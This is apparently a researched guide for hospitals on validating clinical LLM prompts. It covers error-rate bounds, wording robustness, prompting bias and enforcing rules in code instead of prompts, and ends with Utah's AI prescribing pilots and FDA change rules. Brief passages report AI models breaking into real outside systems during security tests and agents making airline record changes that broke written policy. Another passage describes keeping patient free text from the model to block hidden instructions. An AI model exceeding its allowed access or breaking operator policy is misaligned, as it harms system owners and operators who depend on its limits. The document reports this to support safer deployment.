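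The paper reports that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 results, but this counts each condition three or four times, once for every scoring measure. Of the 72 separate conditions, performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 40, fell by 5% to 50% in 28, and fell by more than half in four. Deleting words, which can remove facts, caused all four of the worst falls. Ordinary typos look fairly harmless, since even the mildest typing errors tested altered 10% of the characters, much more than most patients would.

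Garbling the text sometimes raised the score, and one example suggests that this was partly because of the answer key. The model classified an abstract on gallbladder cancer under tumours, but the key listed it under digestive diseases. When "carcinoma" or "cancer" was garbled, the model switched to digestive diseases, matching the key. Clinicians should check the answer key before using it to judge a prompt.

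A patient's tone can also change a model's advice. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite case descriptions to make the patient sound more emotional or less certain, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Five models and a panel of physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time. Its agreement with the physicians fell by 10.1 points when the patient used more colourful language, and Qwen2.5 32B's fell by 15.9.

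A rewrite can accidentally change a case's medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on the cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of rewriting, accuracy fell 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen, but rose 0.8 for the physicians. It fell only 1.3 points for MedGemma 27B, the least accurate model on the original cases. A hospital that tests only on tidy cases can therefore choose the wrong model as well as the wrong prompt.

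Repeating a question in the same words won't show whether the answer depends on the wording. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, an audit outside medicine, found that models gave identical ratings on every repeat for 71% of prompts, but results from differently worded versions of the prompts correlated at only 0.53 on average. It is better to write some of the test cases in two or three ways, such as a clinician's note and an anxious message from the patient, and to run each version several times.

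### What a clean result rules out

If the final test turns up no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is still probably not zero. The formula for how many answers a developer must read to notice a missing requirement, *n* = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − *p*), can also be solved for *p*. If *p* is the chance of a serious error on each test and the tests are independent, the result is the 95% upper limit, the highest error rate consistent with *n* clean answers. In natural logarithms, log(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

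If a prompt produces 300 test answers with no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is 1%. A prompt with a true error rate of 1% would pass all 300 tests only about one time in 20. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, which divides three by the number of tests, to surgeons at a time when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can rule out only a complication rate above 6%.

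Kaur gives the exact numbers for tests of AI models:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean, independent answers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If an error occurs in 1 of every 1,000 leaflets, a hospital that produces 100 leaflets a day would see it about every ten days. The hospital would need about 3,000 tests without the error to rule out an error that frequent.

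The rule holds only for independent tests. Thirty letters run ten times each give 300 answers, but they aren't independent, because a letter that goes wrong once is more likely to go wrong again. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per letter and *ρ* measures how alike the answers to one letter are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.1, the 300 answers count as about 158 independent tests and the limit is 1.9%. If *ρ* is 1, they count as 30 and the limit is 10%. This is only an approximation.

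Some evidence suggests that rare errors are closer to the second case. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The paper counted a failure only when a majority vote over repeated runs gave the wrong answer. This filters out one-off slips, so the failures look more concentrated than a user would find them. Even so, 300 letters run once are better for setting a limit on the error rate than 30 letters run ten times. Running all 300 ten times is better still, because it also catches errors that appear only in some runs.

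The test cases also need to resemble real use, because a prompt that passes its tests on one kind of text may still fail often on another. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots, and found little similarity.

One serious error in 300 test letters raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. Adding a line to the prompt and rerunning the same letters without a serious error doesn't restore the 1% limit, because the prompt now fits those letters. Restoring it takes 300 new letters without a serious error.

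### Have experts check the marking

Running the prompt ten times on each of 300 letters produces 3,000 leaflets. That is too many for clinicians to read, so a program or a second model has to check most of them. If it catches only half of the serious errors, the true upper limit on the serious error rate is twice the calculated one.

The network's guidance recommends checking automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample. This works well for common faults but can miss rare ones. If clinicians reread 100 leaflets that the marker passed and find nothing wrong, then by the 3/*n* rule up to 3% of the passed leaflets could still contain an error, or 90 out of 3,000.

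Planting errors is more efficient. Clinicians can take 100 good leaflets, put one serious error into each and mix them with the other leaflets. A marker that catches all 100 probably misses fewer than 3% of similar errors, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Kaur similarly asks that safety tests be tried on a model known to have the fault they are meant to detect.

### How the choice of prompt biases published studies

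The same problems affect published studies of how good models are at medicine. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* (Berghea, Berghea and colleagues, 2025) argues that prompt quality is a hidden variable in this research and calls the resulting distortion "prompting bias". It cites a review in which 61% of studies of medical prompts reported no baseline without prompt engineering. It also cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which models diagnosed correctly 52.1% of the time, 15.8 percentage points below expert physicians. Most of those 83 studies didn't report their prompts in a standard way, so the meta-analysis couldn't separate the results by prompt.

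An evaluation will underestimate a model if the prompt is poor, for example if it leaves out the patient's test results or tells the model not to reason. It will overestimate the model if the prompt was tuned on the test cases. Comparisons between models can combine both errors when researchers spend weeks on the prompt for their own tool and write a single line for the competing one.

The review shows convincingly that prompts are badly reported, but its case that they explain the conflicting results is less convincing. It strongly links those conflicts to the type of prompt, yet it also cites a comparison of four step-by-step techniques on five models that found no significant difference. Its curve of answer quality against prompt length, which levels off at about 50 tokens and declines after 200, is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, and a single discharge letter would usually exceed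 200 tokens.

The review of cancer treatment advice has a similar weakness. It credits guidelines in the prompt with "substantial gains" because a tool built on Claude 2 scored 89%, against 86% for Claude 2 alone and 78% for GPT-4. Only the three-point gain over Claude 2 isolates the effect of the guidelines.

For a clinic to use a study's result, the study has to publish:

- the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt and the plain prompt used for comparison
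- the exact model version, the provider, the dates and the settings
- how many prompts the researchers tried, and which cases they used to choose among them
- the number of cases, the runs per case and the pass mark
- the number of serious errors and the number of answers checked, with how well the marking agreed with experts

Even careful reports can leave out how many individual answers were harmful. According to Kaur, Anthropic said in its report on Claude 2 that four of 328 test prompts had drawn a harmful response. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the report didn't include how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

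### When to test again

A hospital should retest its prompt with each new model version, because an update can make a model stop doing things that the prompt never asked for. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* warns that users can't always see these updates. The hospital should choose a dated version where the provider offers one, and retest on a schedule where it doesn't. It should also retest after changing providers, because the network's guidance notes that two companies can run the same model with materially different results.

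A prompt needs another test after any edit, even one added line, because a new requirement can cause the model to miss an old one. Laboratories likewise recheck an assay after changing a reagent, and *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends treating the prompt and the settings as part of the validated procedure.

A prompt also needs retesting when it is used for a new group of patients, which is easy to overlook because the software hasn't changed. Telling a model to act as an emergency doctor improved triage for suspected strokes but worsened it for everyday symptoms. A prompt that passed a test on clinicians' notes needs another test, with real people, before patients use it directly, because models that do well on written cases can do far worse in conversation with the public.

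Between tests, someone should keep reading real answers. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, considers monitoring after release necessary to catch drift and unexpected effects in new settings, though it describes the methods as still young. If clinicians read 20 randomly chosen leaflets a week for 15 weeks, with the same model and prompt, and find no serious error, they will have checked 300 leaflets from real use without finding one.

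## Put rules that must always hold outside the prompt

If a hospital writes "Never recommend ibuprofen to a patient who takes warfarin" in a system prompt, the model will recommend it less often. The hospital can also run a short program that checks the patient's medicine list and blocks any answer that names ibuprofen if the list includes warfarin. This program is a rule executor, which is ordinary code that applies fixed rules and returns the same result for the same input.

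A rule in a prompt competes with the rest of the prompt and with the model's habits from training. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 versions of leading models as coding assistants. All 12 followed rules that opposed their usual behaviour less often than they followed rules overall, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. This is a problem for prompt writers because a rule is most useful when the model wouldn't otherwise do what the rule requires.

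Code applies its rule every time it runs, but it can still be wrong. The medicine list may be out of date, or the programmer may have forgotten that Nurofen is ibuprofen. Such a mistake affects every patient with the same combination until someone notices it. One correction then fixes it for all later patients, whereas rewording a prompt can't guarantee a fix.

### Rules in code for customer service

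The clearest comparisons come from simulated customer service. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, gave a mid-sized open model an airline's written policy in its system prompt, including rules against changing the cheapest tickets and against taking certain actions without the customer's confirmation. The model made 353 changes to the airline's records, and 234 of them (66.3%) broke the policy. Under a more lenient reading of the confirmation rule, 36.8% did.

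The researchers then put a program between the model and the booking system. It checked each proposed change against the rules, using only the booking system's data and the customer's messages and ignoring the model's claims about the facts. With this check in place, 3 of 116 changes (2.6%) broke the policy, and the model completed more of its tasks. In a simulated shop, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Breaches can remain because a program enforces the rules as someone coded them, which may not cover everything in the written policy.

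A larger model still needed the program. Llama 3.3 70B broke the airline policy in 86.9% of its changes without the program and in 2 of 28 with it. Newer and larger models may do better, but breaches still occurred in *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses the same simulations. A model judge found them in 14.4% and 15.4% of conversations for the two smallest models and in 5.1% to 7.6% for three larger ones.

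It is easy to make mistakes when turning a policy into code. Yu and colleagues had a model draft the airline rules from the policy, and 37% of the drafts needed repair or rejection. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every action until the customer had been identified, including the two lookups that identify customers. A hospital could make the same mistake with "check allergies before any order" and block the system from reading the allergy record. *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning over legal and administrative rules, reports that many models wrote programs that ran without errors but gave wrong answers. Someone who knows the policy therefore has to check the code and test it on ordinary cases as well as forbidden ones.

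### Letting code choose the treatment pathway

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (October 2026), Lu, Guo and colleagues applied this division of labour to medicine. They built a system called MedDEx and tested it mainly on lung cancer, where guidelines sort patients into scenarios such as "spread to other organs, with a targetable mutation, not yet treated". The scenario depends on the cancer's stage, which combines tumour size (T), lymph node involvement (N) and distant spread (M).

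One case shows how the system works. A surgeon had removed a 1.8 cm tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer.

1. The model read the record and filled in a form with fixed options, recording the surgery, the mutation, the tumour's size and the affected node. It did not choose a treatment.
2. Code worked out the stage from the form (T1b, N1, M0) and then went through the guideline's conditions in order. The cancer had not spread to distant organs, which ruled out five of the nine scenarios. The surgeon had removed all of it, so the code chose "treatment after surgery".
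3. The model received the guideline text for that scenario only and wrote the plan. It recommended at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation, as the patient's own doctor had.

Two other systems, which used the same underlying model, did worse on this case. One missed the affected node, and the other did not settle on a scenario and suggested chemotherapy or any drug that targets EGFR.

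Lu and colleagues then tested whether a better prompt could replace the code. They had a small model choose the scenario from the same patient facts and the correct stage, giving it more help each time. The table shows how often its choice matched the scenario implied by the treating doctor's plan.

| Method | All cases | No distant spread | Distant spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt listing the scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
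| Guideline's entry rules added | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning steps also added | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| Nine worked examples also added | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Code | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

Writing the entry rules into the prompt clearly helped, and all of the gain came from patients whose cancer had spread. Nothing the researchers added afterwards reliably improved the results. A majority vote over five answers gave 36.1%, and forcing the model to pick a scenario without reasoning gave 12.0%.

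The code's advantage also came mostly from patients whose cancer had spread. Choosing their scenario means checking for a mutation, then for earlier treatment that has stopped working, then for the number of tumours, and a small model may not follow that sequence correctly. Its answers were still usually close to the right scenario. When the score counted only the broad group of scenarios, the prompt with reasoning steps matched the code at 94.2%.

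### What the code depended on

The code reached 79.9% agreement when it was given the correct stage, which a real system has to work out. When MedDEx calculated the stage from facts that the model had extracted, agreement fell to 67.0%. When the code had only a free-text description of the patient and the model's own guess at the stage, agreement fell to 24.7%, below the 59.5% that the model reached with the entry rules and the correct stage. Putting the facts in a fixed form matters about as much as applying the rules in code.

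Extraction remained the weak point throughout. With the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, MedDEx got the full stage exactly right in 26.9% of the English cases, compared with 8.1% when the model named the stage itself. The code can't correct for a lymph node that the model missed. A clinician who checks the completed form before the code runs would catch many of these errors.

The effect on the final plans was also smaller than one would expect from the table. Letting the model rather than the code choose the scenario lowered the plan's score for agreement with the doctor by only 4.7 points out of 100, while giving the model all nine guideline sections instead of the relevant one lowered it by 15.7. Much of the benefit therefore came from keeping irrelevant guideline text out of the prompt, which any hospital can do with software that already has the diagnosis on record.

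Agreement with the doctors' plans is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. A simple program inferred the "correct" scenario from keywords in those plans, so some of the code's remaining 20% disagreement may come from keyword errors. Some may also come from doctors departing from the guideline for good reasons.

MedDEx barely improved on a single prompt on MedGUIDE, one of the other two benchmarks, which has 7,747 multiple-choice questions. With Qwen3 8B, MedDEx scored 69.7% and the single prompt scored 68.8%. The code often left several treatments open, and the model still had to choose among them.

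The largest gain was on the third benchmark, where agreement with the guideline's conclusion rose from 83.2% to 96.3%, but that test suited the code unusually well. Chen, Jiang and colleagues created the benchmark in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) by having GPT-5.2 turn guidelines into decision trees and write one case for each branch. Lu and colleagues compiled their code from the same trees, so every case was certain to fit a branch. Real patients may not fit one, because they often have two conditions at once or a result that the guideline doesn't mention.

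### Whether larger models close the gap

Lu and colleagues tested only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a leading model, so the evidence for leading models is indirect.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues gave 16 models the full text of a guideline with each case. Qwen3 8B reached the right final decision 60.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5.4, 65.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The larger models did follow the guideline's steps more closely. On a measure of departure from those steps, where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-5.4 scored 28 and Qwen3 8B scored 48. When the models had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, Sonnet 4.6 was right 45.4% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 23.7%.

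These percentages aren't comparable with MedDEx's 96.3% because the two teams scored answers differently. Qwen3 8B without any code got 83.2% under Lu's scoring and 60.9% under Chen's. Still, GPT-5.4 beat a model that runs on a single graphics card by only about two points, which suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem. *SafePyramid* (2026) also found that even leading models did not reliably apply a content policy supplied in the prompt, and that exceptions and conditions made it harder.

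The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than any of these and may well do better. Even if one matched a hospital's code, the hospital could still have a reason to keep the code, because each of the code's decisions comes with the exact rule that produced it. If the plan is wrong, a doctor can see whether the error is in the extracted facts, the rule or the wording.

### Deciding where each rule belongs

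Moving every rule into code would take a lot of work, and many rules can't be coded. Whether a rule belongs in code or in the prompt depends on how much harm a breach would do, whether someone can write the rule exactly, and whether software can detect a breach. The examples below are for a tool that writes leaflets and answers patients' questions.

| Rule | Harm from a breach | Exact rule possible? | Can software detect a breach? | Where it belongs |
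|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a kind tone | Small | No | Rarely | Prompt |
| Write at about grade 8 | Small | Yes | Yes | Prompt, with a readability check |
| Copy each dose from the letter unchanged | Serious | Yes | Yes | Code that compares the leaflet with the letter |
| Never recommend ibuprofen with warfarin | Serious | Yes | Yes, if the medicine list is right | Code, repeated in the prompt |
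| Recognise an emergency from a vague description | Serious | No | Rarely | A person, with help from the prompt |

A rule can go in the prompt alone if breaking it would be merely annoying. When code enforces a serious rule, it is still sensible to repeat the rule in the prompt, because the model then breaks it less often and the code has fewer answers to block. Each blocked answer makes the patient wait for another one.

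Some rules can be made exact by narrowing them. Applying "Take infections seriously during chemotherapy" takes judgement, but "if the patient is having chemotherapy and reports a temperature above 38°C, show the cancer unit's emergency number" depends on only two facts. The narrow rule will sometimes show the number to a person with a harmless cold, which is a minor drawback. It also misses patients who have a serious infection without a fever, so the broader instruction should stay in the prompt.

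The last row of the table is the hard case. A vague message such as "Dad's a bit off today" may describe a stroke or a bad night's sleep, and a keyword search can't distinguish the two. Given the earlier experiments with warnings, a prompt is unlikely to be enough either. The hospital can have a nurse read such messages, or limit the tool to questions where such ambiguity matters less, such as those about appointments. If it can do neither, it shouldn't offer the service.

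### A prompt with a filter behind it

A cardiac intensive care system shows how the layers work together and how they can fail. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes software that estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating. When the risk passes a threshold, Claude writes a three-sentence alert for the doctor.

The system prompt tells the model not to speculate beyond the data it receives. The software then checks every number in the alert against the values it supplied. If fewer than 90% match, it replaces the alert with a fixed template giving the risk score and two main factors. It also uses the template if the alert doesn't have exactly three sentences or the model is unavailable. The prompt never includes free text from the patient's record, so an instruction hidden in a note can't reach the model. The software, not the model,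 adds the label saying that a machine wrote the text and a physician must review it. The original design left the label to the prompt, and Boulanger considers the change more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

Boulanger tested the checks on 180 alerts written from past patients' data. They rejected seven, all by mistake. Four alerts contained "white blood cell count", and the filter treated "white" as a description of the patient's race. The other three mentioned a risk "within the next 12 h", and 12 wasn't on the list of supplied numbers. Boulanger fixed both faults and reports that the filter has never made a correct rejection on real output. The model may have invented no numbers, or the filter may be unable to catch invented ones, and the test doesn't show which.

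The filter also checks numbers but not meaning. A separate bug labelled every change in a test result as "rising", so the model's input could describe troponin, a marker of heart damage, as rising when it was falling. An alert that repeated this error would pass the filter. The fixed template also passed when it named a factor that lowered the patient's risk as a main reason for the high score.

Layers can also conflict with each other. Boulanger's original design called for a fourth sentence whenever the patient's medicines interacted dangerously, but the sentence-count check would have discarded every four-sentence alert. If anyone had switched the feature on without testing it together with the check, the most important alerts would never have appeared.

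Still, a second layer can reduce errors substantially. If a filter caught 95% of the one-in-77 misses in Yang and colleagues' tests, about one answer in 1,540 would get through, or about one every 15 days for a hospital that produces 100 answers a day. The real rate could be higher, because a filter can miss the same kinds of wording every time. For example, a search for "ibuprofen" catches answers that name the drug but always misses "an anti-inflammatory from the pharmacy".

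### Boundaries that exist outside the text

Stating a limit in a prompt does not enforce it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four security tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

A hospital might tell a model in its prompt to draft prescriptions but not send them, while the software still lets it send them. Removing the permission to send is more dependable than any wording of the prompt, and an administrator can do it in minutes.

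In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, under a pilot agreement that sets limits of this kind. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. If software enforces that list, the AI cannot prescribe a blood thinner, however badly it misreads a patient.

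The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the permission to 12 months and to the services in the company's proposal. The company can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. That gives it a reason to look for errors that the review might miss. Even if the review covered 500 patients and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

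An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew nearly 200 common medicines, excluding controlled substances. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random. If one renewal in 1,000 were wrong, the random reviews would include about one of the ten errors in every 10,000 renewals.

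In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It objected that the state hadn't consulted it, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The objection about outdated treatment is a good one because counting errors wouldn't reveal the problem. Every renewal could match the previous prescription exactly and the patient could still need a different drug. Utah has continued to expand the programme, and Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the newest pilots could eventually run without human review.

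### How regulators treat a changed prompt

A company that builds a prompt into a product for diagnosis or treatment may be making a medical device, while a doctor who types a question into a general chatbot is not. American law exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can review the basis for its advice themselves and don't have to rely on it. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

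In the United States, once a product counts as a medical device, the manufacturer must get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

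Such a plan could, for example, cover moving to a new version of a language model if that version passed a fixed set of tests. The same reasoning should apply to rewording a prompt, because the prompt is part of the product's software. Regulators have written much more about retraining models than about editing prompts, but one added sentence can change a device's behaviour as much as retraining does, as GPT-5's response to a single caution showed.

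Authorisation is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Boulanger notes that most AI devices cleared so far only had to show that they were substantially equivalent to an existing product. Boulanger's system has not yet been classified under Canadian rules. Its software identifies the language model by a name in a settings file, so only each installation's records show which version generated a given alert.

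Utah's agreement with Nolla Health has stricter written terms for changes. The company must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and any amendment needs written approval signed by all parties. Whether a reworded prompt counts as an amendment depends on how much of the prompt the protocol includes.
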